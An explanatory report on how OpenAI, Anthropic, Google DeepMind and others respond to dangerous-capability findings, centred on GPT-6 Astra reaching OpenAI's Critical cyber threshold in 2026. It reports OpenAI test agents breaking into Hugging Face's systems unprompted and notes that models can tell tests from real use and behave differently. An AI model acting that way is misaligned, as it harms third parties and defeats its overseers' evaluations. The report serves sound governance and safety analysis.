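# Whether a dangerous-capability finding should trigger restriction, defensive deployment, or neither

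## What is a dangerous-capability finding, and what can follow from one?

A dangerous-capability finding is a conclusion that an AI model has, or may have, an ability that could enable severe harm. The model's developer or an outside evaluator makes the finding by testing the model. Most developers of the largest models test for the same few abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, breaking into computer systems, and doing AI research without people. A developer's frontier safety framework is its published policy on which abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The framework usually includes capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, that call for particular action once a model reaches them.

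The right action is open to dispute. One option is restriction, which means halting a model's development, withholding it, or limiting what it will do or who may use it. Another is defensive deployment, or "defenders first", which means giving the ability to people who protect against the harm before others get it. A developer may also decide that no special step is needed. The choice became pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at Critical, the upper of the two capability thresholds (High and Critical) in its Preparedness Framework.

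### How evaluators reach a finding

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, with no human help, it can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. No single test measures either ability, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, draws on several kinds of evidence.

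Automated tests are the easiest to repeat, because a program does the grading. One public test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages, and scores how far the model gets towards taking control of the program. Astra scored 100%, but it may have seen these old flaws in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities during the test.

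Expert assessment comes closer to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's security specialists had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system in a laboratory, and gave it source code and ordinary research tools. They monitored it for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research, because the threshold excludes human help. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The specialists then noticed that their copy lacked some of the protections in the commercial version and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also compromised the operating system within 12 hours.

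Outside evaluators also check the developer's work, and their results may differ from the developer's. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security laboratory Irregular, describes challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226, against 34 for its predecessor. Yet it solved none in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That fits poorly with OpenAI's browser result and with a threshold that depends on success against hardened systems. Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. According to OpenAI, its specialists gave Astra web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, whereas Irregular tested without the public internet. Either way, somebody had to weigh the evidence and decide whether Astra met the threshold, because the threshold is a verbal description and no score is enough to settle whether a model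 fits it.

Refusals further complicate scoring. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a refusal looks the same as an inability on a test. Testers can use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training to refuse, as OpenAI did for its most demanding biology tests. They can also adjust the score. On a 60-question test of laboratory know-how relevant to biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' consensus score of 80%. Counting every refusal as correct raised its score to 90%, so the raw score alone would have wrongly placed it below the experts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, instead excludes refused questions from its scores. That method would give about 86% on OpenAI's figures, which is also above the experts' score.

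### Why the result is often "cannot rule out"

A successful attack proves that a model has an ability, but a failed one proves much less, since the testers may not have drawn the ability out. OpenAI describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities" because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different supporting software might reveal more. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside groups have reportedly used such software to get stronger cyber performance from some models than pre-release tests had shown. It adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. In biology, an experiment that directly measured how much a model helps people make a weapon could breach national law or a treaty, so researchers substitute harmless tasks and infer from the results how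 much the model would help.

Developers have acted on findings that they could not confirm. Bengio and colleagues describe several cases from 2025. OpenAI treated two products as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that they had reached that level. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model to be over a threshold for weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's cyber finding for Astra was also unconfirmed at first. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced only that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, but the company paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI published its firm conclusion on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

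"Cannot rule out" thus reflects the limits of the tests as well as what is known about the model. Developers who act on it will sometimes restrict a model that lacks the ability, but if they wait for proof, it may come from an attack. The precaution makes sense where the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse. It also gives developers a reason to invest in better tests, whose results can justify either lifting a restriction or imposing one.

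### Capability, risk and marginal risk

A dangerous-capability finding describes what a model can do, and how well, under given conditions. Capability differs from risk, which is the likelihood and severity of harm and depends on who has access to the model, what they want and whether the safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures that reduce harm without removing the capability, such as refusals, monitoring and protection of the model's weights. The weights are the numerical values that make up the model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

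The risk a model poses depends on its safeguards as well as its capability, as OpenAI's tests of Astra show. OpenAI measured how often the model would build a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attacker could use a given flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with the settings for approved defenders. Its underlying skill was the same in both tests, but the ordinary safeguards kept a stranger from readily obtaining most of it.

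Frameworks rely on capability thresholds mainly because risk is hard to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compares possible thresholds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Aviation regulators can cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on how aircraft fail, but nobody has comparable data for advanced AI. Capability is an indirect proxy for risk, but evaluators can test for it. The Forum's later *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how frameworks usually account for risk. A finding that a model has reached the capability threshold prompts a second inquiry into whether the safeguards make it acceptable to release the model or train it further.

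Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already pose. If attackers can download an equally capable model elsewhere, a new release may add little, even if the ability is alarming. Judging releases by marginal risk keeps developers from restricting abilities that are already common, but the result depends on the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum describes a trade-off between fixed and moving baselines. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, keeps the standard constant but can penalise a careful developer once less careful ones have moved ahead. A baseline that moves with the market permits "risk creep". If each of ten releases raised the chance of a severe attack by 5% over the level before it, each increase would look minor, but together they would raise the chance by 63%.

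### The ladder of responses

A developer with a finding in hand has five broad options, which run from the most to the least restrictive.

| Response | Who can use the dangerous ability | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development | Nobody, if the developer also locks away existing versions | Restriction |
| Keep the model internal | The developer's own staff and systems | Restriction |
| Give it to selected users | People whom the developer has vetted | Restriction for everyone else; also defensive deployment if those users protect against the harm |
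| Release it with the ability blocked | Nobody outside the company, as long as the safeguards hold | Restriction |
| Release it normally | Every user | Neither |

Frameworks already contained most of these options before 2026. In the comparison by Bengio and colleagues, Meta's framework has the company stop development at one risk level and withhold the model from release at a lower one, while Naver, a South Korean internet company, can limit a system to authorised users.

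Releasing a model to selected users first is defensive deployment only if the purpose is defence, as when a company gives it to the maintainers of widely used software so that they can repair that software. A company that gives the model first to its largest customers for general use has restricted access but done nothing in particular for defence.

A single release can combine restriction with defensive deployment, as Astra's did. OpenAI largely blocked the model's advanced cyber abilities for the general public. It reserved them at first for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This approach, known as trusted access, gives verified users abilities that are blocked for everyone else. OpenAI extended it in November with *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes, which it offers to trusted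 defenders.

The ladder ranks responses by how much they restrict, which only roughly matches how much risk they remove. A model kept internal can still do damage. In 2026 OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no malicious user involved. OpenAI now counts unauthorised action by the model itself as a separate route to harm, during development as well as after release. The safety of a release that blocks dangerous requests depends on how well the block works. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to trick it, and the company relies on further monitoring to catch the rest. Limited access can fail if accounts are stolen or approved users exceed their permission. The middle of the ladder is available only while the developer controls access. Once the developer publishes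 a model's weights, anyone can run the model without its oversight, and it can neither vet users nor enforce a block.

### The same skill for attack and repair

Restriction is complicated because dangerous abilities can also have good uses. Finding vulnerabilities is the clearest case of dual use, in which one skill serves harmful and beneficial ends. Attackers and maintainers both search a program for flaws and work out which are exploitable. Maintainers need to know this because they have more reported flaws than time and must repair the serious ones first. The work of the two groups differs only after that, when attackers exploit the flaws and maintainers write, test and release patches. Astra's laboratory tests covered both attack and defense. After the model broke into the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had it write reports on the flaws and draft patches, and passed the findings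 to the maintainers.

Blocking the steps that attackers and defenders share therefore hinders both. OpenAI's monitoring stops users outside its trusted-access programme from using AI agents for large-scale vulnerability research, work that security teams do every day. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions could weaken security by slowing the spread of defensive tools. They add that defenders are already at a disadvantage because attackers can use whatever works, while tools in critical sectors must be reliable before anyone can adopt them, and no standard methods exist for checking the quality of AI tools. The offence-defence balance, meaning which side gains more from a new ability, depends partly on who gets access to it.

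An attacker and a maintainer can ask for the same thing in the same words, so developers often can't tell a request's purpose from its wording. To help maintainers and refuse attackers, they have to consider who is asking, which is the practical argument for vetting users. That argument applies in other fields only to the extent that the ability is useful to defenders there.

### Where the commitments came from

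In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea that developers should decide on a response before they need one. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind that September, and OpenAI followed in December. These policies consist largely of if-then commitments, in which the developer commits to a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that four more joined later.

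One reason to decide in advance is that strong safeguards can take a long time to build, and a company that starts only when a test comes back positive will start too late. The Frontier Model Forum argues that without thresholds fixed beforehand, safety decisions may become ad hoc, and the trade-off between benefits and risks becomes harder to weigh. It is also harder for a company to set its own limits once it has a finished model and waiting customers.

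The commitments began as voluntary, but California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found companies kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, and note that no standard outside audit of compliance exists. All twelve companies that had published policies by December 2025 included measures to limit misuse of a released model, but METR counted nine with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development. Early access for defenders is not among the nine common elements that METR compares.

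## What do published safety frameworks require once a threshold is crossed?

The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ most on whether a dangerous-capability finding can require the company to stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) requires the company to halt development at the Critical capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) requires a delay only in certain competitive situations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) bars release until the company accepts the remaining risk, but lets development continue if the model is secure enough. Under all three frameworks, the company judges whether its own safeguards are adequate.

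### OpenAI: safeguards at High, a halt at Critical

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could cause severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An ability reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing kind of threat significantly worse, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind with no ready precedent.

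A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI must then protect the model to its High security standard. It must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, and against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before using it internally on a large scale. The guidelines for High also commit OpenAI to contributing to better policies and tools for cyberdefence. That commitment is the closest any of the three frameworks comes to defensive deployment, but it does not mention early access. OpenAI could satisfy it by funding open-source security tools without giving defenders special access to the model.

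If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires only that the company halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had specified none when it published the framework in April 2025, and the framework's detailed lists of safeguards and controls are for High. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity.

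The halt lasts until OpenAI meets a condition that it sets itself. The instruction alone would let work resume once the company had written a standard, but another clause adds that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. OpenAI must therefore write a standard and then meet it, but it chooses the content and does not have to publish the standard before resuming. A model that reaches Critical can still be released if its safeguards are sufficient.

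OpenAI accepts three arguments that its safeguards against misuse are adequate: robustness, usage monitoring, and "Trust-based Access". Robustness means that users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, and usage monitoring means that the company catches misuse before it does unacceptable harm. Trust-based access means that the people admitted will not use the model in a way that risks severe harm. OpenAI's examples of it include identity checks, established customer relationships, rules that reserve stronger abilities for trusted users, and gradual release to wider groups with monitoring for abuse.

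The framework requires at least one of these arguments for every plausible known route to severe harm, so trust could in principle justify a whole release. But OpenAI's examples are for models at High, and it does not specify how strict the vetting would have to be at Critical. Its definition of trust-based access also covers only what users will not do, so trusted customers who do no defensive work would qualify just as the maintainers of a web browser would.

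*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, criticises the High standard as "super vague" because "sufficiently minimize the risk" would describe the safeguards for any dangerous ability equally well. The process is more definite than the standard, since OpenAI must compile a report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work and estimates the remaining risk. But two careful teams could follow that process with the same evidence and reach opposite decisions, because the framework does not specify how much remaining risk is too much.

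OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can reject its advice or decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may also commission outside tests and expert opinions, but it is not bound by them.

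### Anthropic: company plans beside industry-wide recommendations

Anthropic's policy centers on a table that lists, for each capability threshold, the company's own plans and what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic commits to carrying out its own plans whatever its competitors do. It uses the industry-wide recommendations as a guide, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

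The policy's table has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth concerns the automation of research, especially AI research. None covers the ability to carry out cyberattacks, so no level of hacking skill would by itself take a model over a threshold.

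Anthropic's policy sets no capability threshold for cybersecurity and requires no particular response, but the company can still act on a cyber finding. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that describes its models' abilities and safeguards and explains why the benefits justify the risks. The reports must cover the threats in the table, and Anthropic may add others. The company also remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026).

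The gap between what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry varies by threshold. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, including programs that screen requests and answers, and expects these to meet its industry-wide recommendation. For automated research, it recommends security strong enough to stop the best-resourced attackers who are outside any credible safety regime. It plans to complete ambitious research projects on how to achieve such security, but does not promise to have it in place when the threshold is crossed.

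The policy's protections against known chemical and biological weapons also exempt trusted users from the screening programs. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic described vetting such partners for both their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use. OpenAI's definition of trust-based access has no comparable test of benefit, although OpenAI can apply one when it chooses users.

#### The dropped commitment to pause

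Anthropic's earlier policy was closer to OpenAI's Critical rule. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if safeguards were not ready before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

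Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought every developer should do because it saw a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may continue and set the pace. The careful company would then lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the move away from "hard commitments" in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that the old policy had never bound the company as tightly as many had thought, because Anthropic could always revise it and had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important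 decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

Karnofsky's point about revision is correct, but it does not fully answer Mowshowitz. People can know that a company may change a promise and still reasonably expect the company to keep it until the stated reason for changing it arises. In its current policy, Anthropic describes a world in which a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, and concedes that this "has not yet arisen", so the company changed its policy before the situation it describes had occurred. However, a promise that Anthropic would have cancelled under competitive pressure offered less protection than it seemed to. Its main value may have been that any cancellation would be public and open to challenge, as this one was.

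#### The commitments that depend on competitors

Some commitments to delay remain in an appendix, which covers three situations. If Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make that argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

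These commitments do not cover the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which some competitors are careless. The two commitments to delay also do not apply to a model whose only dangerous capability is hacking, because "highly capable" means that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on its expectations of future models and its rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was not over the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The policy counts an expected doubling of the pace of AI progress as meeting the threshold, so the two statements are compatible. But meeting the threshold does not by itself require a delay, because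 the policy's commitments to delay depend on whether a highly capable model exists or is imminent, and on what competitors have.

Judgements of the evidence can also differ. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

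Anthropic slowed down in November and presented the step as voluntary. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continued. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. TechCrunch's account is more specific, since it gives the length of the delay and the stage of work affected.

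The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. A company without a binding rule can evidently still restrain itself, but outsiders cannot predict when it will do so or hold it to a date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, and that legislation should slow it down. One of his proposals would let government agencies block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This resembles the commitment that Anthropic dropped, except that it would apply to every company. It is consistent with Anthropic's argument that restraint works poorly when only one developer practises it.

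### Google DeepMind: no release until the company accepts the risk

Google DeepMind bases its framework on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes protective measures. These are not equivalent to OpenAI's "Critical" level. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant but less than severe risks. These cover weapons of mass destruction and misalignment, but not cybersecurity.

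Google DeepMind's framework has one critical level for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's thresholds instead describe what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in hardened systems. To apply Google DeepMind's level, assessors must consider who would use the model and what damage they would do, so their finding about capability already includes a judgement about risk.

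Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds designed to trigger before a model reaches the critical level. After an alert, it assesses how close the model is to that level and draws up a response plan, which will usually consist mainly of safeguards. If the company thinks the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may instead move the alert threshold.

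Once a model reaches the critical level, Google DeepMind must prepare a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the model is safe enough for its intended use. It can release the model only after its own "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The assessment may cover how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, how often people have misused similar models, and what rivals already offer. The framework does not specify who performs this governance function or set a maximum acceptable risk.

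Google DeepMind's framework makes it easier to continue development than OpenAI's Critical rule does. For a model that people might misuse dangerously, it requires deployment safeguards only for external release, while further development depends on how secure the model's weights are. Google DeepMind recommends security that protects against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, but it may accept another level as adequate, for instance if it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

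The framework does not recommend more security for a model that is good at cyberattacks, even though states may want to steal it. Google DeepMind expects automated cyberdefence and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft, and concludes that the benefits of stronger security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. This argument assumes that defenders will have the necessary tools in time, but the framework contains no duty to equip them.

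Internal use can also be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed. Google DeepMind considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. It treats models acting on their own as a misalignment risk. Once a model might be able to evade basic oversight and significantly undermine human control, the company periodically assesses the risk, including from high-risk internal uses, and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable.

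Google DeepMind normally assesses a new model for critical capabilities before its first external release. A footnote in its framework allows it to skip that assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance function would accept the risk even of a model that had reached a critical level. Outsiders can therefore get access to a model before any finding, whereas OpenAI treats trust as a safeguard to apply after a finding. Google DeepMind's framework also lists user verification among possible safeguards and notes that small, private releases may be much less risky than public ones. It therefore permits trusted access after a finding too, but doesn't give defenders priority.

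### When a rival releases first

These frameworks define dangerous capabilities against a fixed baseline, so a rival's release does not usually cancel a finding. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. For new biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI. Rivals' releases matter later, when a company decides how strong its safeguards need to be, so a model can remain officially dangerous while its safeguards weaken.

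OpenAI sets the most explicit terms for this. It may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has produced or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. Three conditions apply:

- OpenAI must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

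The public acknowledgement matters most because it lets outsiders check the other two conditions. The requirement to stay more careful than the rival still lets a company lower its standards a long way, as long as it remains slightly more careful than its least careful competitor. Rivals can also influence the decision less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk already created by other companies' models when it makes its ordinary judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not attach the three conditions to that judgement.

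Anthropic relies on disclosure and higher-level approval. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve it if a decision to proceed rests in major part on an argument from marginal risk, meaning that Anthropic's models add little to the risk others have already created. If Anthropic relies on such an argument when industry-wide risk is high, the report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of proceeding, and describe what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if the marginal risk is small.

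Google DeepMind considers other public models as an ordinary part of its assessment. If a similar model has weaker safeguards, the company may conclude that its own release is less likely to increase risk materially. It requires no special approval for this argument and does not promise to announce when it has relied on it. It also warns that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

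All three companies have a reasonable case for considering rivals. But each has a commercial interest in finding that its rivals are equally capable and less careful, and evidence about rivals' internal safeguards is hard to obtain. OpenAI's clause at least requires a public statement that others can dispute.

### The other frameworks, and which of them order non-release

METR's December 2025 comparison covers twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42. Meta's 2025 framework was the most explicit about withholding a model. It required Meta to stop development at the highest level of risk, where a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. At the level below, Meta could not release the model until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Because of the word "uniquely", a model that merely matched existing tools might not have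 reached the highest level, so rivals had more influence over Meta's threshold than they have over OpenAI's.

Microsoft promised in its 2025 framework to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. G42 said it would restrict deployment if it could not reach the required level of safeguards, and pause development if it could not reach the required level of security. Amazon committed not to deploy a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards, which is similar to OpenAI's rule for High.

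xAI used a number. Its 2025 framework allowed deployment if a model answered fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted questions. That tests the safeguards rather than the underlying ability, so a very dangerous model could pass by refusing reliably. xAI also envisaged reserving the full abilities of a future model for trusted parties, partners and government agencies. Again the text allowed selective access without making defence the condition for it.

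Each of these rules lets the company go ahead with a model once it has reduced the risk or strengthened its safeguards. How strict a framework is in practice therefore depends on how the company decides it has done enough.

### How well the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

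Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specified the capability levels at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. The lack of a numerical risk tolerance explains much of the vagueness in phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable level". Without one, a company can carry out every step of its process and outsiders still can't tell whether it should have decided not to proceed.

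The scores measure what the documents contain, not how companies behave, and a company may take more care than its framework requires. A low percentage also does not mean that safety is unlikely, because the method gives credit for written procedures that may vary in importance. The grades predate the third version of Anthropic's framework and the current Google DeepMind text. Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause would probably lower its score on the criteria for halting, while its regular Risk Reports and provisions for outside review might raise its score on other criteria.

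### What the law makes binding

GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers have mostly required companies to adopt and follow such frameworks, leaving the companies to choose the thresholds.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess their models and apply safeguards. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

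The law requires developers to respond to a dangerous-capability finding as they have promised, whether by halting or only by assessing the risk, and does not prescribe a response of its own. This gives companies a reason to promise less, since an ambitious rule exposes them to penalties that a vague one does not. Companies must publicly explain changes to their frameworks, which partly counteracts this incentive, but the statute does not stop them from weakening those frameworks.

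The EU's code of practice covers the decision itself in more detail. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the code is a voluntary way to show they have done so. Signatories agree to define in advance which risks they will accept and to proceed only if they judge a model's risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting the model, withholding it or withdrawing it from the market. The code lists limiting access to vetted users as a possible safeguard. The Act's obligations apply whether or not a provider signs, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

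Both regimes cover cyberattacks. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including cyber offence, and California's definition of catastrophic risk includes certain cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic must therefore consider cyberattacks despite the gap in its policy. The company calls that policy voluntary and says it meets SB 53's requirements through separate compliance documents.

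OpenAI has made a similar division. Its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company's practices align with the California law and the EU code. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and said that the new document applies the relevant parts. Readers therefore need to check which document contains a promise to know whether it is enforceable. The Preparedness Framework clearly and publicly commits OpenAI to halt at Critical, but appearing in that framework does not by itself make the commitment a legal duty.

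### The three main frameworks side by side

The entries below concern cyber findings except where they state otherwise.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: finds and exploits zero-day vulnerabilities of all severities in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and executes new attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | None for cyberattacks; four thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research | One critical level: enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
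| **Required action** | High: security controls, and safeguards before release and large-scale internal use. Critical: halt development until a Critical standard exists, then meet it | No set response to a cyber finding; Risk Reports every three to six months. Conditional commitments to delay apply to models that automate AI research | Safety case before external release; adequate security for further development |
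| **Trusted access** | Yes, as a listed safeguard, with examples for High | Yes, through exemptions for trusted users in the biological and chemical safeguards | Yes, through user verification and limited releases; a small release to trusted testers may precede the full assessment |
| **Who decides** | The chief executive or a delegate, on internal advice; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
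| **If a rival releases first** | May adjust safeguards under three conditions, including public acknowledgement | May argue from marginal risk; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the argument plays a major part | May count the rival's model as a reason why its own release adds less risk |

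## What happened when OpenAI's highest cyber threshold was reached?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September 2026, 27 days after first warning that the model might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. In between, it paused part of its work on Astra, tightened security and monitoring, and largely blocked ordinary users from advanced cyber work. Its Preparedness Framework had called for halting development until the company specified a Critical standard. It is debatable whether OpenAI complied, because it let some work on Astra continue and does not appear to have published such a standard.

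### From the first warning to the release

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. These requirements included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. The company also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests, and planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

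According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber concerns. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI still intended to release Astra eventually.

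On 18 August OpenAI described a wider slowdown. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and a significant share of the work on Astra were still on hold. Engineers were moving the Astra work to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

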